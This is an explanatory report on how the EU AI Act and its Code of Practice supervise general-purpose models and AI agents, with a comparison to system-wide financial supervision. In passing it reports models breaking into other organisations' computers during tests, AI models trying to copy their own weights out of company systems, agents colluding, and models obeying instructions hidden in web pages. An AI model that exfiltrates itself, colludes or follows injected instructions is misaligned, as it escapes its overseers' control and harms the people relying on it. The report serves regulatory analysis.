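# The EU AI Office, the scientific panel's alerts and the supervision of systemic risk from AI agents

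## The AI Act's two sets of rules and the tasks of a systemic-risk supervisor

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since. Most of it works like product safety law. A company that wants to sell an AI product in the EU must meet requirements that are stricter for more dangerous uses, and national authorities check that it does. A shorter part covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of these models itself, through its AI Office. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office formal warnings about risks.

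Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for models. Companies build these models into agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, and agents from different companies have begun to interact. It is unclear whether a law that supervises models one developer at a time can address harms that arise between agents. The European Commission describes its answer in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* as "only preliminary".

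### Models, systems and agents

Suppose company A trains a large language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot book a flight on its own. Company B, a travel start-up, pays for access to the model and adds written instructions, a web page for customers, a connection to airline booking services and a way to pay. The result is a travel-booking agent, which the Act classes as an AI system. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model is an essential component of a system, but becomes a system only when someone adds further components such as a user interface. Under Article 3 of the Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can integrate it into many kinds of downstream product.

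The line between model and system is less clear than the example suggests. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of systems and 43 of models, with some double counting, and much ambiguity about the boundary between the two. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. Under that definition, company B's instructions and booking connection belong to the system.

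The boundary between the rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose models matters because fixing a system can leave the fault in the underlying model. Sun and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which the Italian data protection authority stopped in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train its model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model.

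Duties under the Act depend on a company's role. A provider develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. Company A is therefore the provider of the model, and company B, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", is the provider of the agent. An insurance firm that gives the agent to its staff for business trips is a deployer. Somebody who books a family holiday with it is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

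Company B could also train the model further on travel data. Under the Commission's rough test, B would become the provider of a modified model only if this extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission says few modifications reach that level at present, so most companies that build agents on someone else's model remain providers of systems only.

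"Agent" has no legal definition. The European Commission sees broad agreement that an agent, at a minimum, takes in information from its environment, processes it, and carries out actions that may affect that environment. A narrower definition, more useful for supervision, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools with limited human direction. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself a system, so in the Commission's view both sets of rules apply to it.

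B's agent might also negotiate with a hotel's agent, which company D built on a different model, and the two might settle the bill over company E's payment platform. An agent ecosystem is a population of agents, models, tools and platforms from different companies that act on one another. Its characteristic danger is interaction risk, the risk of harm from how several systems act on one another. If an airline announced a strike, for example, thousands of AI travel agents might each reserve a spare seat or two on other carriers. This would be a sensible precaution for each customer, but within minutes every flight would show as full, even though no model had malfunctioned and no provider had done anything unusual. Among the definitions in Article 3, only that of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" mentions interaction with other AI systems, and the Act uses that term mainly in its rules for high-risk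 products.

### Who enforces what, and from when

The rules for systems depend on what a system is for, and the Commission describes four levels. The top level covers banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which are either part of regulated products such as medical devices or have a use that an annex lists under eight sensitive areas, including employment and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight. The third level carries only transparency duties. For example, people talking to a chatbot must be told that it is a machine. All other systems carry no obligations, and when the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that they would make up 85% of AI systems.

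A travel-booking agent does not serve any of the listed high-risk uses, so the system rules require little more than that it tell its users it is an AI and not manipulate them in the ways the Act bans. The same agent could be high-risk if it were used to screen job applicants instead. For a large share of ordinary agents, the heavier obligations therefore fall on the provider of the model.

The rules for general-purpose models apply however a model is used, and they bind only its provider. An employer who buys licences for a model already on the market has no duties under them, not even to check whether the model complies. Every model provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess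 and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among its examples of such harm.

The two sets of rules also have different enforcers. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the model rules and must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to *Article 88*, a page in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. National authorities supervise most systems, but the exceptions grew in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises systems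 whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise some fields, such as critical infrastructure, even if one company made both the model and the system.

The AI Office therefore oversees company A's model, and a national authority oversees company B's travel agent. If company A launched its own travel agent, the AI Office would oversee both the model and the agent.

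The rules also start at different times. The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules, by 16 months for the listed sensitive uses and by 12 months for regulated products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; transparency rules for systems |
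| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The Future of Life Institute explains in its overview of the enforcement powers that the one-year gap between the model duties and the power to enforce them was meant to give providers time to adjust. The gap for the rules on AI systems is longer and matters more for agents. Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply even to an agent that ranks job applicants.

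The AI Office is legally a function of the Commission, so the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. The European Commission's *European AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff in the spring of 2026, in six units, one of them for AI safety. The units also promote AI in health care, robotics and industry, so not all of these staff work on supervision.

The scientific panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models and systemic risks. The Commission appointed its 60 members for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and the panel had met once by early August. Its particular power is to issue qualified alerts, which are reasoned warnings to the AI Office about systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists these alerts among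 the panel's main contributions to enforcement.

The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises the Commission and coordinates the national authorities. The Advisory Forum gives technical advice on matters such as standards. It is much larger, with 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026).

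### What a supervisor of a whole system does differently

Financial regulators have long distinguished between supervising individual firms and supervising the system as a whole. The classic statement of the distinction is *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000), a speech to bank supervisors. Andrew Crockett was then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. In his terms, a "micro-prudential" supervisor tries to make the failure of each institution unlikely, while a "macro-prudential" supervisor tries to limit the cost to the economy when a large part of the financial system fails. Crockett compared the system to a portfolio of securities. The first supervisor gives each security equal and separate weight, and the second looks at how the whole portfolio performs.

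Correlation matters for the second aim, since ten banks with the same exposure can fail together. A supervisor should also demand more of a bank whose size or position means that its collapse would hurt many others. Comparing a firm with its peers, the standard check for a supervisor of single firms, becomes less informative because it relies on the average firm behaving well.

Crockett's central point was that actions which are reasonable for each institution can be bad for all of them. A bank that tightens lending in a recession is prudent, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and the loans on every bank's books get worse. The spare airline seats follow the same pattern. Crockett also objected to the view that a system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. He argued that this standard is stricter than necessary, since an occasional failure does little harm,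 and that meeting it may still not be enough, since what matters is how each institution is made sound and what their efforts add up to.

He also held that the two kinds of supervisor differ in their objective and in their view of how harm arises, and much less in their instruments. Both must use tools that act on individual institutions. The AI Office can therefore still be a systemic supervisor when it addresses its requests and orders to single providers. It would fall short if it chose those requests and orders without considering how the providers' models and agents affect one another.

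Few people took up the idea until the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Supervisors had mostly checked banks one at a time, while many banks held similar mortgage investments and paid for them with short-term loans. When prices fell, these banks sold at the same time, which pushed prices down further, and lending to the rest of the economy fell sharply. The BIS's *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* says the crisis exposed the limits of supervising firms one at a time, after which more and more countries gave an authority a mandate for the stability of the whole financial system.

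*Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016) takes stock of macroprudential practice. It is a joint paper by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20. It defines systemic risk as the risk of widespread disruption to financial services, with serious consequences for the real economy, when all or part of the financial system is impaired. (In the AI Act, the same term means a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.) The paper lists four kinds of power that authorities have found important: to obtain information, to adjust the requirements on firms, to designate firms as systemically important, and to initiate changes to the boundary of regulation when risk builds up outside it.

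The IMF (2013) had earlier named four similar abilities: assessing systemic risk, deploying tools, closing gaps in regulation and closing gaps in data. Neither list includes warning, which belongs with them because the body that spots a danger often cannot act on it. In France and Germany, for instance, the central bank submits its analysis and proposals to a separate committee that decides, and the European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU set up after the crisis, works chiefly through warnings and recommendations. With warning added, the tasks in the literature can be grouped into five.

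1. See the whole population. A bank supervisor starts with a register of licensed banks and must still look beyond it, because the joint paper expects authorities to monitor risks from activities outside banking. For agents, the task means knowing roughly which agents are active, on whose models they run and through which platforms they meet. The AI Act's public database is for the high-risk areas, so a travel-booking agent would not appear in it.

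2. Decide who falls under supervision. This covers both singling out the firms that matter most and extending the rules to a new kind of firm. In an agent ecosystem the dangerous node might be a model provider, but it might equally be a platform on which agents trade messages, or a small company whose tool thousands of agents call.

3. Collect data across firms. Seeing the population means knowing who is there. This task requires the power to obtain comparable facts from many of them, and from other authorities. After the strike, the logs of company A, company B and the airline would each show normal behaviour, and only the three together would show a pile-up.

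4. Warn. Somebody has to tell those who can act, early enough and with enough evidence that they have to respond.

5. Order measures. The authority must be able to change what firms do, and in a systemic case to change what several firms do at the same time. An order to company B to stop reserving spare seats would achieve little if every rival's agent carried on.

One authority need not perform all five. The joint paper finds large differences between countries and no single model that suits them all, and it calls its lessons tentative because many countries had not yet been through a full financial cycle with the new arrangements. It states more firmly that authorities tend to act too late or not at all, because the benefits of acting early are uncertain while the costs are immediate, and that legal powers alone do not solve this problem. Many countries have tried to counter it with clear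 objectives, published assessments and majority voting, which prevents a single reluctant member from blocking a decision.

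## The Code of Practice and the classification of systemic-risk models

No one has to assess the model behind company B's travel agent for large-scale harm unless the model counts as one with systemic risk. Articles 51 and 52 of the Act set the rules for that classification, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells out the duties that follow from it.

### How a model enters the class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page in its online edition of the amended Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

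Nobody can measure a model's capabilities precisely, least of all before it is finished, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The total covers everything the provider does to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training (the long first run over huge amounts of data), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. It excludes the computing power the model uses after deployment, such as when it answers a customer or makes a booking.

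A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the requirement, or after it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that training takes a lot of planning, so a provider should know that its model will cross the threshold before it finishes the model. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model while its provider is still training it. The notification must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

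The provider can use the same notification to contest the classification. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules, the provider's duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end if the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

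The Commission can also designate a model without a notification from its provider, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. This covers models that the provider failed to report and models below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, these alerts supplement the AI Office's own monitoring. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

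For designations the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which it can amend by delegated act. Recital 111 gives the main examples. Two of them concern how the provider built the model: the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The rest bear directly on agents:

- The number of business and end users. Every company that builds on the model is a potential source of agents with the same weaknesses.
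- The level of autonomy and scalability, which for an agent means how long it can work without a person and how many copies can run at once.
- The tools the model has access to, such as a web browser, a payment service or a program that runs code.

The criterion on tools is awkward because Sun and colleagues would count tools as part of the system, not the model. To apply the criterion, the Commission has to look at the products that other companies build with the model.

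### A widely used model below the threshold

Suppose company F trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, four fifths of the threshold. The model is cheap and handles tools well, and several thousand companies run their agents on it.

The presumption does not apply. In principle, F must still notify the Commission if its model matches the frontier on benchmarks, because the duty depends on high-impact capabilities and the compute threshold only creates a presumption of them. But F would be judging its own model against a standard with no numerical threshold. The Commission's FAQ describes the notification duty only in terms of the compute threshold, so F would probably not notify.

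If F uses another 2.5 × 10^24 operations before release to make the model better at agent tasks, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and F must notify. If company B instead does the same extra training on F's finished model, the combined total is still above 10^25, but B stays just below the Commission's rough test for becoming the provider of a modified model, which is a third of the original compute, or about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. It is unclear whether anyone would then have to notify.

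If nobody does the extra training, the model can be classified as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designates it. The Commission could cite the model's thousands of business users, long autonomous tasks and access to payment tools. It could add that a single flaw, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in web pages, would appear in thousands of companies' agents on the same day. This is the kind of correlated exposure that Crockett wanted supervisors to look for.

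F would reply that its model is mid-range and that any danger comes from what other companies have connected to it. The wording of Article 51 helps the Commission, because equivalent "impact" is enough, and Recital 111 mentions a model's reach. F could then cite the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's case would be arguable but difficult.

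It would also need facts that F may not have. F knows how many companies pay for access but may know little about what their agents do. If F has released the model for anyone to download, F may not even know who uses it. A designation would bind only F and leave the duties of the companies that run the agents unchanged.

### The Code's safety chapter

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider has four further duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* describes the first two. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical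 infrastructure. Developers of open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

The Act leaves the detail to the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the safety rules. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof.

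A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing description of how it manages risk. The framework defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one that the signatory's current model has not reached. It also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when the signatory's models will reach that tier. The signatory sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework internally.

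**The risks.** Before release, the signatory identifies the systemic risks of the model, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Four risks are compulsory:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
2. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. Large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks.
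4. Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks from its own model. The Code gives a broad list of examples, from major accidents to risks to economic security. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes these requirements as an improvement on what companies did before.

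Evaluations must bring out the model's full capabilities. Testers must match the skill of likely misusers and give the model the tools it would have in expected use. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

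A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, and add safeguards such as input and output filters. The weak point is that the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its own product.

The company must protect the model against theft by outsiders and insiders. Its defenses must be designed for at least an outside team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to one million euros. Insiders include AI models, which might try to copy their own parameters out of the company's systems. These requirements don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

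By the time the model goes on the market, the AI Office must have access to a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under which conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report contains the test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. It can agree to receive the full version up to 15 business days late if it has an interim report and regards the company as acting in good faith.

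### Tools, agents and collusion in the chapter

The chapter covers models, not AI systems, but it requires providers to consider how others will foreseeably build their models into systems. Several passages mention agents, and they differ greatly in force.

| Part of the chapter | What it covers | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|---|
| List of risk sources | Use of tools and computers, autonomy, interaction with other AI | Consider these when identifying systemic risks |
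| Model evaluations | Tools and software in the expected use | Test the model with equivalents |
| Safety mitigations | Techniques for safe agent ecosystems | Nothing specific, since this is one example among several |
| Model Report updates | New tools, more computing power at run time, new uses in AI systems | Update the report if the change materially undermines the safety case |
| Documentation on request | How others have built the model into systems | Describe this as far as the company knows |

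The list of risk sources comes closest to addressing interaction risk. It includes a model's tendency towards "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. It also includes access to tools, which explicitly include other AI models and systems. A provider that ignored how its model behaves among other agents would therefore have trouble showing that it had followed the chapter.

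But interaction is only a possible source of risk here, not one of the four compulsory risks. A provider therefore has to assess whether its model's interactions with other agents could cause one of those four or amount to a further systemic risk. Collusion between agents in a cyber-attack would clearly qualify. The problem with airline seats in the strike example probably would not, because the chapter treats only risks specific to high-impact capabilities as systemic, and agents running on ordinary models could cause the same problem.

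The requirements for evaluation are similar. A provider must test its model with realistic tools, which for a model that powers an AI travel agent would mean booking and payment services. The appendix on evaluations does not mention testing the model alongside other companies' agents, where collusion or conflict would show up. Samwald and colleagues do list "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents" among possible safeguards, giving model identification, special communication protocols and incident monitoring tools as examples. These are sensible, but most work only if several companies adopt the same ones, which the chapter does not require.

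Monitoring after release has a similar limit. A signatory that runs its own agents must monitor its model inside them. For agents that other companies build, the chapter suggests methods such as user feedback, incident forms and watching public forums, and lets the signatory choose which to use.

### Who has signed

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. On 9 September 2026, the official list on the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* showed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission had listed 28 in April. Eight small companies and organisations are no longer on the list and one has joined, but all the large developers remain.

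The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies the safety chapter binds in practice, because the chapter concerns only the few that develop models with systemic risk. Companies without such models may also sign it, and the European Commission then expects them to say which of their models they will apply it to.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it supports AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions go too far. It must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

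Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to Euronews, it objected that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong course on AI. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Act still binds these companies if they offer their models in the EU. A company that has not signed has to argue that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses the argument. Supervisors can compare signatories' reports more easily because they follow one template, while a non-signatory can choose its own format.

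The signatories have a joint taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to make sure that companies apply the Code consistently. They could also use it to agree on common safeguards for agents, since most of the big Western developers already belong to it.

### Is compute the wrong measure?

The threshold has drawn criticism since before the model duties applied. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that laws such as the AI Act assume that capability comes mainly from ever larger training runs. By then, companies were getting more out of models through "reasoning" at inference, when a trained model is being used. He also thought the word "model" had become a liability, because systems and agents might replace models as significant sources of risk. He expected the threshold to matter more than a presumption should, because it is the only clear cut-off available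 to an office with limited staff.

Part of the argument rested on reports of diminishing returns from larger training runs, which other researchers disputed at the time, as Caputo acknowledged. But the objection does not depend on those reports. The same trained model can do more if it has more time for a task, better tools, or several copies that check each other's results, and none of these increases the total computation used in training.

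There are still good reasons to keep the threshold. A provider can calculate its compute before the model exists, which is impossible with a benchmark score. Caputo himself credits the approach with keeping regulation focused on a few well-resourced companies and away from ordinary users. The objection is also weaker for reasoning models than it first appears, because training a model to reason takes place before deployment and counts towards the total, so only the computing power used at run time is left out.

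For models already in the class, the Code largely meets the objection. Signatories can use run-time compute as a trigger for new tests, and they must update their Model Report if more run-time compute or access to new tools materially undermines the safety case. The objection still applies to models that never enter the class. Company F's model, with good tools and plenty of time, might outperform a larger model without them, and the AI Office would have no routine way to find out. The Commission can designate such a model once it knows about it, so the problem is mostly a lack of information.

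Caputo recommends more transparency and more monitoring of other inputs, including inference compute. A rule on inference compute would have to specify whose compute counts. When thousands of companies run a downloaded model on their own servers, its developer does not pay for the inference and may never see it, yet the Act's duties for models apply only to the developer.

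## The first information requests of August 2026 and the AI Office's powers of investigation

For the first year of the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the AI Office could ask providers to cooperate but could not compel them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, describes the Office as "very cooperative" in that period. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal information requests, which are legal demands for documents or answers. These requests are an early step in enforcement. Later steps can include the Office's own tests of a model, restrictions on the model's sale and fines.

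### What the Office asked, and whom

The Commission has neither published the requests nor named the companies that received them. Outsiders rely on officials' statements and on lawyers, whose accounts disagree about the date and how many companies had to answer questions on safety.

A law firm's guide on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which is too late. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, had already quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that the requests went out "this week". Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, gives the date as 24 August, as Mätzler does. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote the following weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*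 (2026).

MLex reported a spokesman's statement that more than 30 firms in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. That figure is best read as the total, with only a smaller group answering on safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules, and that some developers of the "most advanced" models were among those that received requests. Mätzler also writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties.

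According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know from developers:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Most of this matches the Code's safety chapter. Virkkunen did not mention questions about how a model behaves among other companies' agents.

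The copyright requests had a simpler trigger. Euractiv had found that many providers gave little or no information about their training data, despite the duty to publish a summary. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

Some leading developers may have received no information requests in August. Virkkunen said the Commission did not write to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. On 1 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said only that the Commission was "in close contact" with both companies.

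On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an article on the Arabic-language news site عرب 48. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. A poor answer may not be evidence of one either, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

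### From a complaint to a request

The Act's enforcement steps run roughly from mild to severe, but the Commission does not have to take every one.

| Step | Article | When the Commission may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 89 | At any time, including checks on whether signatories follow the Code |
| Information request | 91 | When it needs documents or answers to assess a provider's compliance |
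| Evaluation of the model | 92 | If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Measures | 93 | When necessary and appropriate, with an extra condition for systemic-risk safeguards |
| Fine | 101 | After preliminary findings and a hearing, for an intentional or negligent breach |

Suppose company B discovers that the model behind its travel agent obeys instructions hidden in web pages, and that company A's documentation gave no warning of this. As a downstream provider, B may lodge a complaint with the AI Office under Article 89. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions B thinks A has infringed and explain why. Mondaq's guide notes that a well-supported complaint can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry. If the Commission opens proceedings against A because of the complaint, it must hear B before closing them.

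The Office has opened a dedicated channel for such complaints, along with a Whistleblower Tool for people who work with providers. Its Complaint Tool is for everyone else but, according to the European Commission, covers only providers of AI systems that the Office itself supervises. A traveller who loses money through B's agent cannot use it, because a national authority supervises B. Article 89 does not help the hotel whose own agent, built on company D's model, settled a bill with B's agent, because the hotel is not a downstream provider of A's model. Harm from interactions between agents often falls on such third parties, who have no formal way to complain to the Office about the model behind the other agent. The Office could still learn of the problem from a national authority, its own monitoring or a qualified alert by the scientific panel.

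The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if it needs the information for its own work.

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term, and the law firm Orrick (2024) has drawn lessons from that field for companies facing the AI Act. In competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The company must answer only once the Commission issues a formal decision. Mondaq's guide describes a similar distinction between requests and decisions for the AI systems that the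 Office supervises.

Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to answer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, likewise writes that refusing a request is punishable on its own. Yet Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request if the first went unanswered, and that a company would risk a fine only then. The Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires.

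The August round also shows that the Commission can question dozens of companies at once, which is part of a systemic supervisor's job. After the airline strike, it could ask A and D on the same day how their models behave in agents that reserve seats, and compare the answers. But the questions must serve to assess each provider's compliance, and Article 91 requires only model providers to answer. The Commission could not use it to obtain the records that would show the pile-up, because the airline and company E's payment platform hold them.

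Requests could also help with company F, whose widely used model stays just below the compute threshold, provided the Commission knows about F. F's technical documentation must state how much computing power it used for training, and F must provide this on request. Models under an open-source licence are exempt from that documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, but the Commission can still ask F for the figure as additional information.

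### Testing a model

The Office may evaluate any general-purpose model if the provider's answers are not enough to judge its compliance. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for instance after a qualified alert, without first finding the provider's answers insufficient. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's consent.

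The Act left the details of such tests to implementing rules. These entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand much more access than an ordinary customer gets. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can also demand the same access as the company's own employees and set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not delay the work.

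The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record its access. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and learn what the investigators suspect, or train the model to pass.

Independent experts may carry out the tests for the Commission. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward because the Code encourages developers to bring in outside evaluators, so the people with the most experience testing advanced models are likely to have worked for a developer recently. The rules do not automatically exclude such experts, and the Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel without a separate selection procedure.

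Each access decision concerns one provider's model. The rules do not forbid a joint test, but to see how agents built on A's and D's models behave together, the Commission would need access to both models and, for each, a reason for testing that relates to that model or its provider. The Commission has shown some interest in agents by devoting one lot of a tender for technical assistance to evaluating their safety and security.

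Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. According to Mondaq's guide, the powers to conduct interviews and inspect premises come from Article 75a, which covers AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent powers for models. The Office could therefore visit a company to investigate an AI agent that books travel and runs on the company's own model, but it would have to investigate the model itself through documents and remote tests.

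### Measures, commitments and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The measures fall into three groups, and the conditions differ:

- Steps to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation, copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission can request these without testing the model.
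- Safeguards against systemic risk. The Commission can request these only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level.
- Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The condition on safeguards makes evaluations more important. If A's documentation is incomplete, a few letters may be enough to fix it. If A's documents suggest that its safeguards against large-scale cyber-attacks are weak, the Commission can fine A for breaching its duty to reduce systemic risks. But it has to test the model before it can ask for better safeguards under Article 93, so this power is of little use unless the AI Office can test models quickly.

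The most severe measures are themselves risky. If the Commission withdrew A's model, every agent built on it would have to stop or switch to another model, including those of thousands of companies like B that had done nothing wrong. Many would probably switch to the same few alternatives. This is a good reason to prefer milder measures where they work.

A provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid a dispute by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Commitments bind only the company that offers them, but the Commission is free to seek similar ones from several providers at once, for example to make their agents identifiable to other agents. This would be the closest equivalent to a measure for the whole ecosystem, although it would depend on each provider being willing to commit.

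The implementing rules add interim measures for urgent cases. Even before it opens proceedings, the Commission can stop a provider from making a model available if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It must first find, on a prima facie look at the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act. This lets the Commission act quickly, but it excludes cases like the airline seats, where the harm may be urgent and no provider has broken a rule.

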